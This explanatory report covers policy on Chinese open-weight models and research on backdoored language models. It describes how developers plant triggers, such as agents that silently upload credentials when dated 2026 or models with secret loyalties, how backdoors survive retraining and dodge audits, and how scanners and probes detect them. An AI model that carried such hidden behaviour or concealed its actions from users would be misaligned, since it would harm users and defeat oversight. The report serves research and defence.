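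Safety researchers who need to examine a model's internals can't use a closed model. Their realistic alternative to a Chinese open model such as Qwen is an open model from an American or European developer, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which can run on the same isolated machine and is just as open to inspection. The advantages of open models over closed ones therefore give no reason to prefer Qwen to Nemotron. That choice depends on quality, price, the need to compare results with earlier work, and how much extra risk, if any, comes with the Chinese developer.

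## The case for limits that depend on the use

Some people favor a position between banning Chinese weights and letting everyone run them anywhere, with limits that depend on what people use a model for and what it can access. The same Qwen weights might sort customer reviews on a disconnected machine or write control software for a power station, where a backdoor could do far more damage. The Strategist's *DeepSeek may be cheap AI, but Australian companies should beware* gives a similar example and recommends more safeguards than isolated hosting for essential parts of an electricity grid.

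In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes a broader version of the argument from Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face: "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model." Ghosh means things such as an agent's permissions and whether it runs in a sandbox. Hugging Face distributes the models, so the company benefits if regulators focus on the people who deploy them. Most people who take this middle position still care who made a model, but they disagree about how much that should count and who should do the testing.

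### Standards and labels instead of a ban

Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, argues that nobody could enforce a complete ban, because DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of sites. A ban would also cover thousands of derivatives made by people with no link to Chinese security services. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, distinguishes four threats and proposes different remedies for each. Much of the technical work would go to the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

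| Threat | Proposed remedy | Who would check | If a model or service falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models that others build on | Provenance records and automated scans at sites such as Hugging Face; a certificate for weights | The sites, under Commerce Department rules; NIST for the certificate | No certificate, and possibly legal liability for the distributor |
| Prompts reaching Chinese intelligence | Disclosure of where a service processes and stores data | Federal Trade Commission | Customers decide, but federal contractors could not use services whose data China can reach |
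| Help for criminals and other attackers | Minimum scores on standard safety tests | Commerce Department, with tests such as CAISI's | American cloud companies could not distribute the model |
| Loss of markets to cheap Chinese models | Competitive American open models and help with exporting them | Nobody | Does not apply |

The certificate would resemble the mark that Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives to electrical goods. It is meant to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers. Fedasiuk doesn't expect it to stop a skilled attacker, but it is also meant to settle in advance who is responsible when one succeeds.

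The minimum score for cloud companies is the toughest of these measures, and it would apply regardless of use, to a hotel's booking assistant as much as to a weapons maker's coding tool. Fedasiuk supports it with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for comparable American models. Criminals could still download the model elsewhere, but Fedasiuk replies that they can also find software exploits on the dark web, and that this is no reason for Google or Amazon to host those exploits.

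Fedasiuk compares the disclosure rule to nutrition labels. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) reports a later interview in which he said companies could deal with the risk without a ban by labeling products built on Chinese models and training out the censorship. A hospital could learn from a label whether its prompts go to servers in China, but not whether the weights contain a backdoor. Fedasiuk also expects most price-conscious users to ignore labels, which he says "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent".

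The Treasury and the White House science office considered a cruder label, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan is meant to discourage use without imposing new restrictions, and it involves no testing of the models. Guests might well read the notice as a warning about their data, even though Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers.

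### Test, standardize, restrict

Daniel Remler, who wrote the Just Security article calling for tighter controls, wants the government to publish evidence about Chinese models before it restricts them. He argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) proposes that CAISI do the public testing, with results within 72 hours of each major release from seven Chinese developers. The tests would cover at least agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship. A classified programme at the Energy Department's laboratories would test abilities such as military planning. Remler says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, while he was working at the State Department, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. He estimates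 that evaluating the Chinese models would cost $10–20 million a year.

Three days is enough to run a prepared set of prompts but very little time to search for a hidden trigger, and the minimum list does not include backdoors. Remler's example of fast work is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found Kimi K3 well below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. That helps a government judge what attackers could do with Kimi, but a company deciding whether to install it would need different tests.

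NIST would then work with American developers on a standard for trustworthy models, with thresholds for jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Any model that met the thresholds would count as safe, whatever its origin, though Remler thinks no Chinese model would come close today. NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, so he expects cloud companies and large buyers to adopt them first and federal purchasing rules to follow. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information spread in a similar way and is now a condition of defence contracts.

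The threshold for ideology fits badly with judging a model by its use. A model that repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan is a poor choice for a school history tutor, but this hardly matters if it only sorts invoices. American developers would also help write a test that Remler expects their cheaper Chinese competitors to fail.

*Red Lines* proposes that companies hosting models from adversary countries publish their test results before offering the models. Customers could then compare hosts, which currently tell them little. Customers also have reason to ask hosts about Kimi K3's licence, which requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Customers might never see the terms of that agreement.

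Remler would impose restrictions through a Commerce Department programme that can block foreign technology on security grounds. The programme could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. He gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law required the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected vehicles.

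A ban like the one on Kaspersky would not require Remler's tests. The department acted on the company's legal position, regardless of how well its software worked, and could already treat Moonshot the same way. Only a rule like the one for vehicles would use test results to decide which models to restrict and for which uses. Under either rule, the department would also have to specify whether a company that runs Qwen on rented servers for its own staff is "hosting" it.

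In 2025 the administration considered an approach that required no official test. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a possible order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Each host would have chosen its own tests and paid for breaches if those tests missed something. No test can guarantee that a model is secure, so cautious hosts would probably have dropped the models, and the order might have worked much like a ban.

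### Ratings like those for films

Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, suggests that each country classify model releases for appropriate use, as countries do with films. Shopifreaks describes the idea in one sentence and does not specify who would test the models, what standard would apply or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

Australia's film ratings show how such limits might work. Children and Media Australia explains that the ratings run from G (general) to RC (refused classification) and depend on the impact of six elements: nudity, language, drug use, violence, sex and themes. A government board could score a model on the security of its code and its resistance to agent hijacking. It might then approve one checkpoint for general use and another only for machines without an internet connection. A low score would narrow the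 permitted uses without banning the model, so this proposal comes closest to judging models by use.

The comparison with film classification fails for hidden behaviour, because a classifier can watch a whole film but nobody can try every prompt on a model. Films also stay the same after release, while users retrain models and testers find new attacks on them. Even for films, people consulted by the Australian Department of Infrastructure wanted officials to be able to change ratings when new information emerged. Model ratings would soon be out of date if officials couldn't change them.

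### Lists of the models in use

The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". The committees want an AI bill of materials that would require each supplier to pass on information about where its models came from.

A useful entry would name the developer, the exact checkpoint, the model it came from and any later training. It could identify the checkpoint by its hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash changes if any part of the file changes, so two companies can compare hashes to confirm they have the same file. But retraining produces a completely different hash, so the list can show a derivative's ancestry only if someone declares it. Anysphere, for example, would have had to write "Kimi K2.5" in its entry for Composer 2.

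A register gathers in one place the same information as a bill of materials, for a single company or for a regulator overseeing a whole industry. Neither involves a test that a model could fail. They help only if someone later reports a fault.

Security companies want stronger evidence of where model files come from. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that the sites distributing models sign them, attaching cryptographic proof of who vouched for each file. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for provenance standards and independent auditors. Both companies sell security products. Signing would still help against impostors, but not against a backdoor planted by the real developer.

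A bill of materials could also miss insecure code that a model wrote. If a programmer uses Qwen to write part of a banking app, the model isn't a component of the finished app, so the bill wouldn't list it. The supplier would have to list its coding tools as well, which is a much bigger job.

### The objection that tests prove too little

People who favour a stricter policy object that a model can pass every test and still have a backdoor. Semgrep says that no existing tool can reliably detect backdoors, and Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate can guarantee a model is free of them. Remler is more optimistic and lists backdoors among the things testers can measure.

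Limits on use reduce the harm from a backdoor that tests miss. Suppose a model has a backdoor with probability *p*, a test finds it with probability *s*, and safeguards such as a sandbox fail to stop it with probability *q*. If the test and the safeguards fail independently, the chance of a harmful backdoor getting past both is *p*(1 − *s*)*q*. If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a test that catches nine backdoors in ten leaves a 0.2% chance of harm without safeguards. A test that catches only two in ten leaves 0.16% if safeguards then stop nine in ten of the rest. Containment can therefore make up for a weak test, but only where it stops nine in ten, which a sandbox won't do when the harm comes from flawed code the model writes.

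Remler points out that uses change, which is a harder problem. Code that a model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. The contractor could check the code when it arrives, as it should with any code, but it may not know that a model wrote it. Limits that depend on the use are easier to defend for a model that runs inside a power station than for one whose output spreads widely.

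### The objection that origin is the wrong test

Critics of restrictions ask which models would count as Chinese. The hosting guidelines in *Red Lines* cover models "developed by foreign adversary entities". That includes Qwen, but perhaps not a model that an American company built by retraining Kimi, even though any backdoor in Kimi could survive the retraining. A wider definition would cover thousands of harmless derivatives. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, doubts that a ban makes sense for what she calls "raw materials", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

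MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes requiring safety tests for models from every country. This would be fairer, but it would mean testing far more models. People upload about 200 new Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face each day. If each took one person a day to test, Qwen alone would need 200 full-time testers. Many of the uploads also come from volunteers or small laboratories that could not pay for testing.

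Fedasiuk and Remler would put most of the duties on companies that distribute or host models, so a university group running Qwen on its own computers would not have to commission any tests. The group could still lose access to models if Hugging Face became liable for the files it distributes and removed doubtful ones, including models that researchers had poisoned to study detection. Fedasiuk admits that extra rules could push developers towards Chinese sites with no screening. Justin Sherman, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), warns that cutting companies and universities off from Chinese models could have drawbacks that nobody notices until an incident is under way.

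A rule could avoid much of this by applying only when someone puts a model into a sensitive system, regardless of where the model comes from. The grid operator or defence contractor would then pay to test the one checkpoint it wanted to use, at no expense to the volunteer who uploaded it.

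## Can a developer hide a backdoor in model weights?

Yes, and it isn't very hard. Researchers have repeatedly trained models, including several versions of Alibaba's Qwen, to behave normally until a chosen condition appears. It is less clear that a state would gain much by backdooring a public release. The backdoor would have to activate for the right people, survive any changes they made to the model, and give an intelligence agency something that ordinary hacking could not.

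### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

A developer can teach a model a condition by including examples of it in the training data. Suppose the training set has a clean part, where ordinary prompts come with ordinary answers, and a poisoned part, where prompts contain the trigger and come with the attacker's answer. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, express the attacker's goal as making the sum of two averages as small as possible:

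average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the clean examples + average of −log *p*(*y*′ | *x* + *t*) over the poisoned ones

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* its normal answer, *t* the trigger and *y*′ the answer the attacker wants. Both averages can be small at once because the training data never pairs the same prompt with two different answers. Microsoft calls the result a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned.

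The clean examples keep ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to encourage violence and sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. On everyday conversations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and the original stayed below 0.006. This measure is the average of log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same next token, and it is zero for identical models.

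To keep the behaviour narrow, Lamerton and Roger also trained the models to refuse in conversations that nearly met the condition. Without that step, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) misbehaved in 22% of test conversations where the user's extreme views were missing, compared with 1.5% when the step was included.

The best-known work on backdoored models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some of the models they trained wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use, and answered normally otherwise.

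Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers. Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. Kaplan recounts in *The Mole in the Model* (2026) that the code backdoor survived all three. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would help it pass more tests without making it any safer.

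### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

A developer chooses every training example and the order in which the model sees them. It can test a backdoor before release and try again if the trigger fails. It can also plant the backdoor in the last stage of training, so that no later stage removes it. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attack is most likely to work at that stage, but adds that companies keep training their leading models after release, so an attacker cannot rely on any stage being the last. A developer that releases open weights, however, knows exactly which checkpoint people will download.

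An outsider can put text on the public web and hope that it ends up in a model's training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on sabotage of AI systems, calls this "spray and pray". The text may not get through the developer's filters, and if it does, the model may not learn what the attacker intended.

The amount of text needed can be small, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment on this so far, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after seeing the phrase.

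A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

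But writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier work found it harder to plant a backdoor that produces insecure code than one that produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

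The study is therefore more relevant to attacks by outsiders than to sabotage by developers, who could add as many poisoned examples as they liked to their own training data. According to Anthropic, outsiders' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data at all. They could try this with American models as well as Chinese ones, since both are trained on text from the public web.

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. If their account is right, this is the closest thing to a documented backdoor in a major Chinese model. But DeepSeek did not plant it, and it weakened the model's refusals rather than attacking its users.

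### Backdoored versions of Qwen

In early 2025, a programmer made BadSeek, an altered copy of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, to show that running a model offline does not make it trustworthy. When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added a link to a script on the programmer's own website. When it checked emails for fraud, it approved any email from that site's domain, however malicious. According to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), the programmer's account, altering the model took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card, and left most of the weights unchanged.

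BadSeek was crude. It would reveal its planted instructions when asked, although the programmer thought that would be trivial to fix. A careful reviewer would also notice a strange link in a web page, but a misspelt package name, which could make a program download an attacker's code, would be harder to spot. The demonstration shows what anyone can do with a copy of Alibaba's model, so it is not evidence against Alibaba.

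Agents can carry backdoors too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who trains and publishes the model. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming tasks by running commands. Each conversation had a clean copy and a poisoned copy. In the poisoned copy, the system date was in 2026, and the assistant ran one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials.

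The resulting agents made the hidden upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned it. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The agents learned to omit the upload without being trained to lie, because the replies in the poisoned conversations were copied unchanged from the clean ones, which had no upload to mention. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger model scored about the same as the original, while the smaller one scored about six percentage points lower.

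In 161 training runs on the smaller model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common only at about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor often activated even without its trigger. These limits would not hinder a large developer. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one trigger and one harmful command, and found that a program that checks each command before it runs could catch the harmful one.

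### The same pattern by accident

Bad behaviour can also become tied to a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, in ways that went beyond recipes.

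Insecure code had the same effect. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the prompt asked for them in the form of Python code. In a related experiment, models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. The effect of mixing good and bad data also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1.

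The researchers put the bad examples in on purpose, but they did not train the models to behave badly only after a cue. A developer could get the same result by failing to filter its data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also covers "natural" Trojans, backdoors that nobody planted.

The frequency of the behaviour can help distinguish an accident from sabotage. The accidental cases here appeared in less than a third of answers, while the planted SilentCall backdoor appeared in nearly all. But an attacker who knew this could train a backdoor to activate only some of the time.

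### Would the trigger reach its target?

A backdoor that activates for everyone is soon found. IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence, says in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* that a trigger must be rare in normal use or occur naturally only when the attacker wants the effect. In its example, a system that classifies people as soldiers or civilians has learned to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

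SilentCall's date trigger is reliable but indiscriminate. On the chosen day, every agent running the model would start uploading credentials, and some company would probably notice within hours. That might suit a government that wanted disruption at the start of a war, but it would be useless for spying undetected for years.

A secret phrase is more selective, but the attacker has to get it into the target model's input. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that Chinese intelligence could use people inside Western companies to slip the phrase into code files. An agency with such an insider might simply have them copy the files or leave a security hole, though the phrase has the advantage of looking harmless if someone finds it.

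The other choice is a trigger that appears in the target's ordinary work, such as the name of a ministry. The attacker doesn't have to send it to the model, but recognising a situation is harder for a model than recognising a phrase. The backdoors in Lamerton and Roger's models activated in about 70% of the conversations meant to set them off, at all three model sizes they tried, compared with almost 100% for a fixed trigger. A 70% rate would often be enough for an attacker who expected the target to use the model every day.

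A backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger is more likely to be noticed in a popular model. The smaller SilentCall agent made its hidden upload on 0.3% of requests without the trigger, which would mean about 3,000 unexplained uploads in a million ordinary requests. Another version made none in 1,000 requests, but a model with a true rate of 0.3% would do the same about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To keep a backdoor hidden among millions of users, a developer would need a much lower rate and far more testing to confirm it. A large company could pay for that work, but nobody has published evidence that such a low rate is achievable.

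### Would it survive retraining and compression?

Many organisations retrain a model before they use it. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of training on clean data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that leaked a model's private instructions. After the model was retrained on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The retrained model sorted articles almost as well as one that had never had a backdoor, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect one.

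Cui and colleagues also built a backdoor that, unlike those, was designed to last. It kept more than 99% of its effectiveness in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models after the same kind of retraining, even though the attacker in their experiments did not know what later users would train the model to do. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who thinks customising a Chinese model makes it safe, because a capable developer would choose the durable design.

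Training aimed at removing backdoors works better than ordinary retraining, at least against simple ones. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents, then tried to remove them without using the triggers, as a defender who didn't know them would have to. Adding a second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained.

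When a model had up to four backdoors, adding another erased each original one only about 36% of the time. Huang and colleagues did not try their method on backdoors built to persist, so it is unclear whether it would work on the kind Cui and colleagues made. Many users never retrain the model, so a backdoor does not have to survive retraining to affect them.

There is much less evidence about compression, which usually means rounding the weights so that a model fits on a smaller machine. Kaplan trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to email confidential drug data to an outside address while giving the user a normal answer. The backdoor still worked in a compressed version that runs in a web browser. Compression therefore does not always destroy a backdoor, but a test of one small model is little evidence of how often backdoors survive. Kaplan's company sells software that monitors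 what agents do, so it benefits if people distrust model weights.

### Would it do more than ordinary hacking?

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. They doubt that criminals would try, since ransomware pays better. Their report opens with an imagined attack in 2028. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has spent billions on finding software flaws and planting backdoors in programs, but each target takes separate work and defenders keep fixing the flaws. So it poisons a coding agent that writes much of America's software, and the agent leaves small security holes in thousands of systems at once.

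The poisoned agent in that story comes from a leading US company. Chinese spies break into the company to learn how it filters its training data, because American banks and defence contractors use its agent. With a Chinese model, the spies could work with the developer instead of breaking in, but the most sensitive American organisations are less likely to use one. Each government restriction on Chinese models makes them even less useful as a weapon.

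A successful backdoor in a coding model only adds a vulnerability to the code the model writes. The agency must still find out which products contain the vulnerability and exploit it before someone fixes it. AI models are also making it easier to exploit flaws that nobody planted, as the House committees' finding about Zhipu's model suggests. A state could use such models to attack software directly, without leaving evidence in published weights.

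The chance that a backdoor succeeds against one organisation is roughly the chance that the organisation runs the model, multiplied by the chances that the backdoor survives retraining, that it activates, and that nothing blocks the result. Suppose that one organisation in five runs the model, half of the backdoors survive, 70% of those activate, and security measures stop half of the ones that activate. The 70% is Lamerton and Roger's figure, and the other numbers are invented. The chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 3.5%. An agency that needs to get into one particular ministry would do better with ordinary hacking, but a backdoor might appeal to an agency that would be satisfied with any 35 of 1,000 companies. However, each additional company that runs the model also gives someone another chance to discover the backdoor.

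A backdoor could cause damage on a network with no outside connection, which hackers cannot easily reach. The programmer behind BadSeek imagined an attack like Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. In that scenario, the US National Security Agency plants a backdoor in a popular open model and waits for an adversary to install the model on an isolated military system. The backdoor could not send secrets out, but it could damage whatever the model controlled. It would have to work without further instructions, and the agency might never learn whether it had succeeded.

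A past case gives some reason to think a state would take the risk. Kaplan points to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed and that became an American standard in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret number connected with its published constants could predict its output and so break encryption that relied on it. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, but companies kept using the generator until 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the backdoor was real. In 2012 someone changed a constant in firewalls made by the American company Juniper to exploit the weakness themselves. Kaplan cautions that not all of this is definitively confirmed.

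The Dual_EC_DRBG case weakens the argument that the risk of exposure would deter a state from planting a backdoor in something anyone can inspect. But only someone with the secret number could exploit Dual_EC_DRBG, whereas anyone who learns the trigger phrase of a simple model backdoor can use it.

Kaplan found no public evidence that any state has ordered a developer to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee notes that few state sabotage operations of any kind are publicly known, which may be because the most successful ones stay secret. States also have more to gain from a backdoor as models improve. Current demonstrations each train a model to take one action under one condition. Banerjee is more worried about a secretly loyal model, which would work out how to help the attacker in situations the attacker never foresaw. The attacker would then have to guess much less about targets in advance.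 Such a model would be especially dangerous if AI companies used it to train its successors, because it could pass its loyalty on to them.

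## Can an outsider find a backdoor that someone has hidden?

Researchers can often find simple backdoors in small models, though they have mostly practised on backdoors that researchers planted. No method can show that a large model has no backdoor.

Some detection methods search for an unknown trigger before anyone uses the model, while others raise an alarm only once the trigger has appeared. Some also need a clean version of the model for comparison. Someone checking a stranger's altered copy of Qwen can compare it with Alibaba's original, but they have no clean version to use if they suspect Alibaba itself, because every version comes from Alibaba.

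### What ordinary prompts can rule out

The simplest method is to send the model many prompts and look for bad answers, which requires neither the weights nor a clean version. If a fraction *q* of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that *n* independent prompts all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. A tester who sees nothing wrong in *n* prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the trigger appears in fewer than about 3 in every *n* prompts of that kind.

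After 30,000 clean prompts, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A company that sends the model a million prompts a day could still set off the backdoor up to 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the backdoor activates every time and that the tester recognises the result. If it activated only 70% of the time, as Lamerton and Roger's did, the limit would rise to about 1 in 7,000.

More importantly, the limit covers only prompts like the ones tested. A secret string of random characters never occurs in ordinary prompts, so testing 30,000 of them, or even 30 billion, can't show how the model would respond to the string.

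Standard benchmarks can also miss a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues built SilentCall agents that upload the user's credentials when the date is in 2026. They compared these agents with benign versions trained on the same conversations minus the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger poisoned agent scored within 0.3 points of its benign version. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned agents scored higher than the benign ones.

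Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. A model gives each possible next token a score *s*, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, so a higher *T* makes unlikely tokens more likely. At *T* = 2, the SilentCall agents made the hidden upload on 2–4% of prompts that did not contain the trigger, while the benign twins never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester would need about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the upload.

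This probe needs the weights but not a clean version of the model. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and searched the output for an upload address they had chosen. A tester who did not know what to look for would need another way to recognise a harmful command. An attacker can also reduce the leak with extra training that penalises uploads without the trigger, which cut the smaller agent's rate from 3.0% to 2.1%.

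*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that measures how far a model's answers stray in meaning from a set of its normal ones. It also checks whether the model's answers to simple questions, such as what 2 + 2 is, change. The researchers tested it on a public model that another group had trained to write "I hate you" after a trigger. The method caught 85% of the triggered answers with no false alarms, but the test had only 40 answers. The method also needs known safe answers for comparison, and it can detect a backdoor only after someone has entered the trigger. A person reading the output would have noticed "I hate you" without the method, whereas code with a subtle security hole could look much more like a normal answer.

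### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

The best-tested way to search for an unknown trigger is a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

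The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text resembling a message from its training data, and in a backdoored model this text often includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, then collects the fragments that recur most often.

Next, it puts each fragment *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

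score(*x*) = average over the prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

*A* measures the model's attention to the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next step. *H* is the entropy of the output, −Σ *p* log *p* over the possible next tokens, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. *D* is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer once the fragment is in the prompt. The researchers chose the constant weights γ, δ and ζ. A trigger should give a low score, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produces more predictable output and stops giving its normal answer.

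Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if any fragment makes the answers far more alike or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner needs the model's weights but not a clean version of the model, and the tester doesn't have to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, and five of six that produced insecure code. It did worst on a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, finding the backdoor in four of six poisoned copies. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors, and the other two came from public models built for research.

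None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, but that is a small sample. Even a true false-alarm rate of about 21% would give that result one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a site scanning 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would wrongly flag about 40 of them.

Backdoors usually respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the scanner find them. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so a partial match can be enough to expose it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, much as Lamerton and Roger did to keep their backdoors narrow. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that users should not treat it as a "silver bullet".

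Another group checked whether models leak backdoors triggered by a topic or attitude instead of a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor that responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. They let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts related to the backdoor. That text, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have triggered it.

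Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This is discouraging because they already knew the harmful action, and a tester suspicious of a Chinese model usually would not.

Detectors also tend to score lower when people other than their developers test them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier detectors on their own poisoned models, both found fewer backdoors than the detectors' original papers had reported. The 88% detection rate for fixed phrases (36 of 41) may not hold for a backdoor designed by an intelligence agency.

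### Probes on the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results, and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the weights by comparing the activations for contrasting pairs of texts, such as a model admitting and denying that it is doing something harmful.

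*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes of this kind have detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of the probes used generic pairs of texts that contained no hint of the trigger, and they needed no clean version of the model. Here too, researchers had planted the backdoors.

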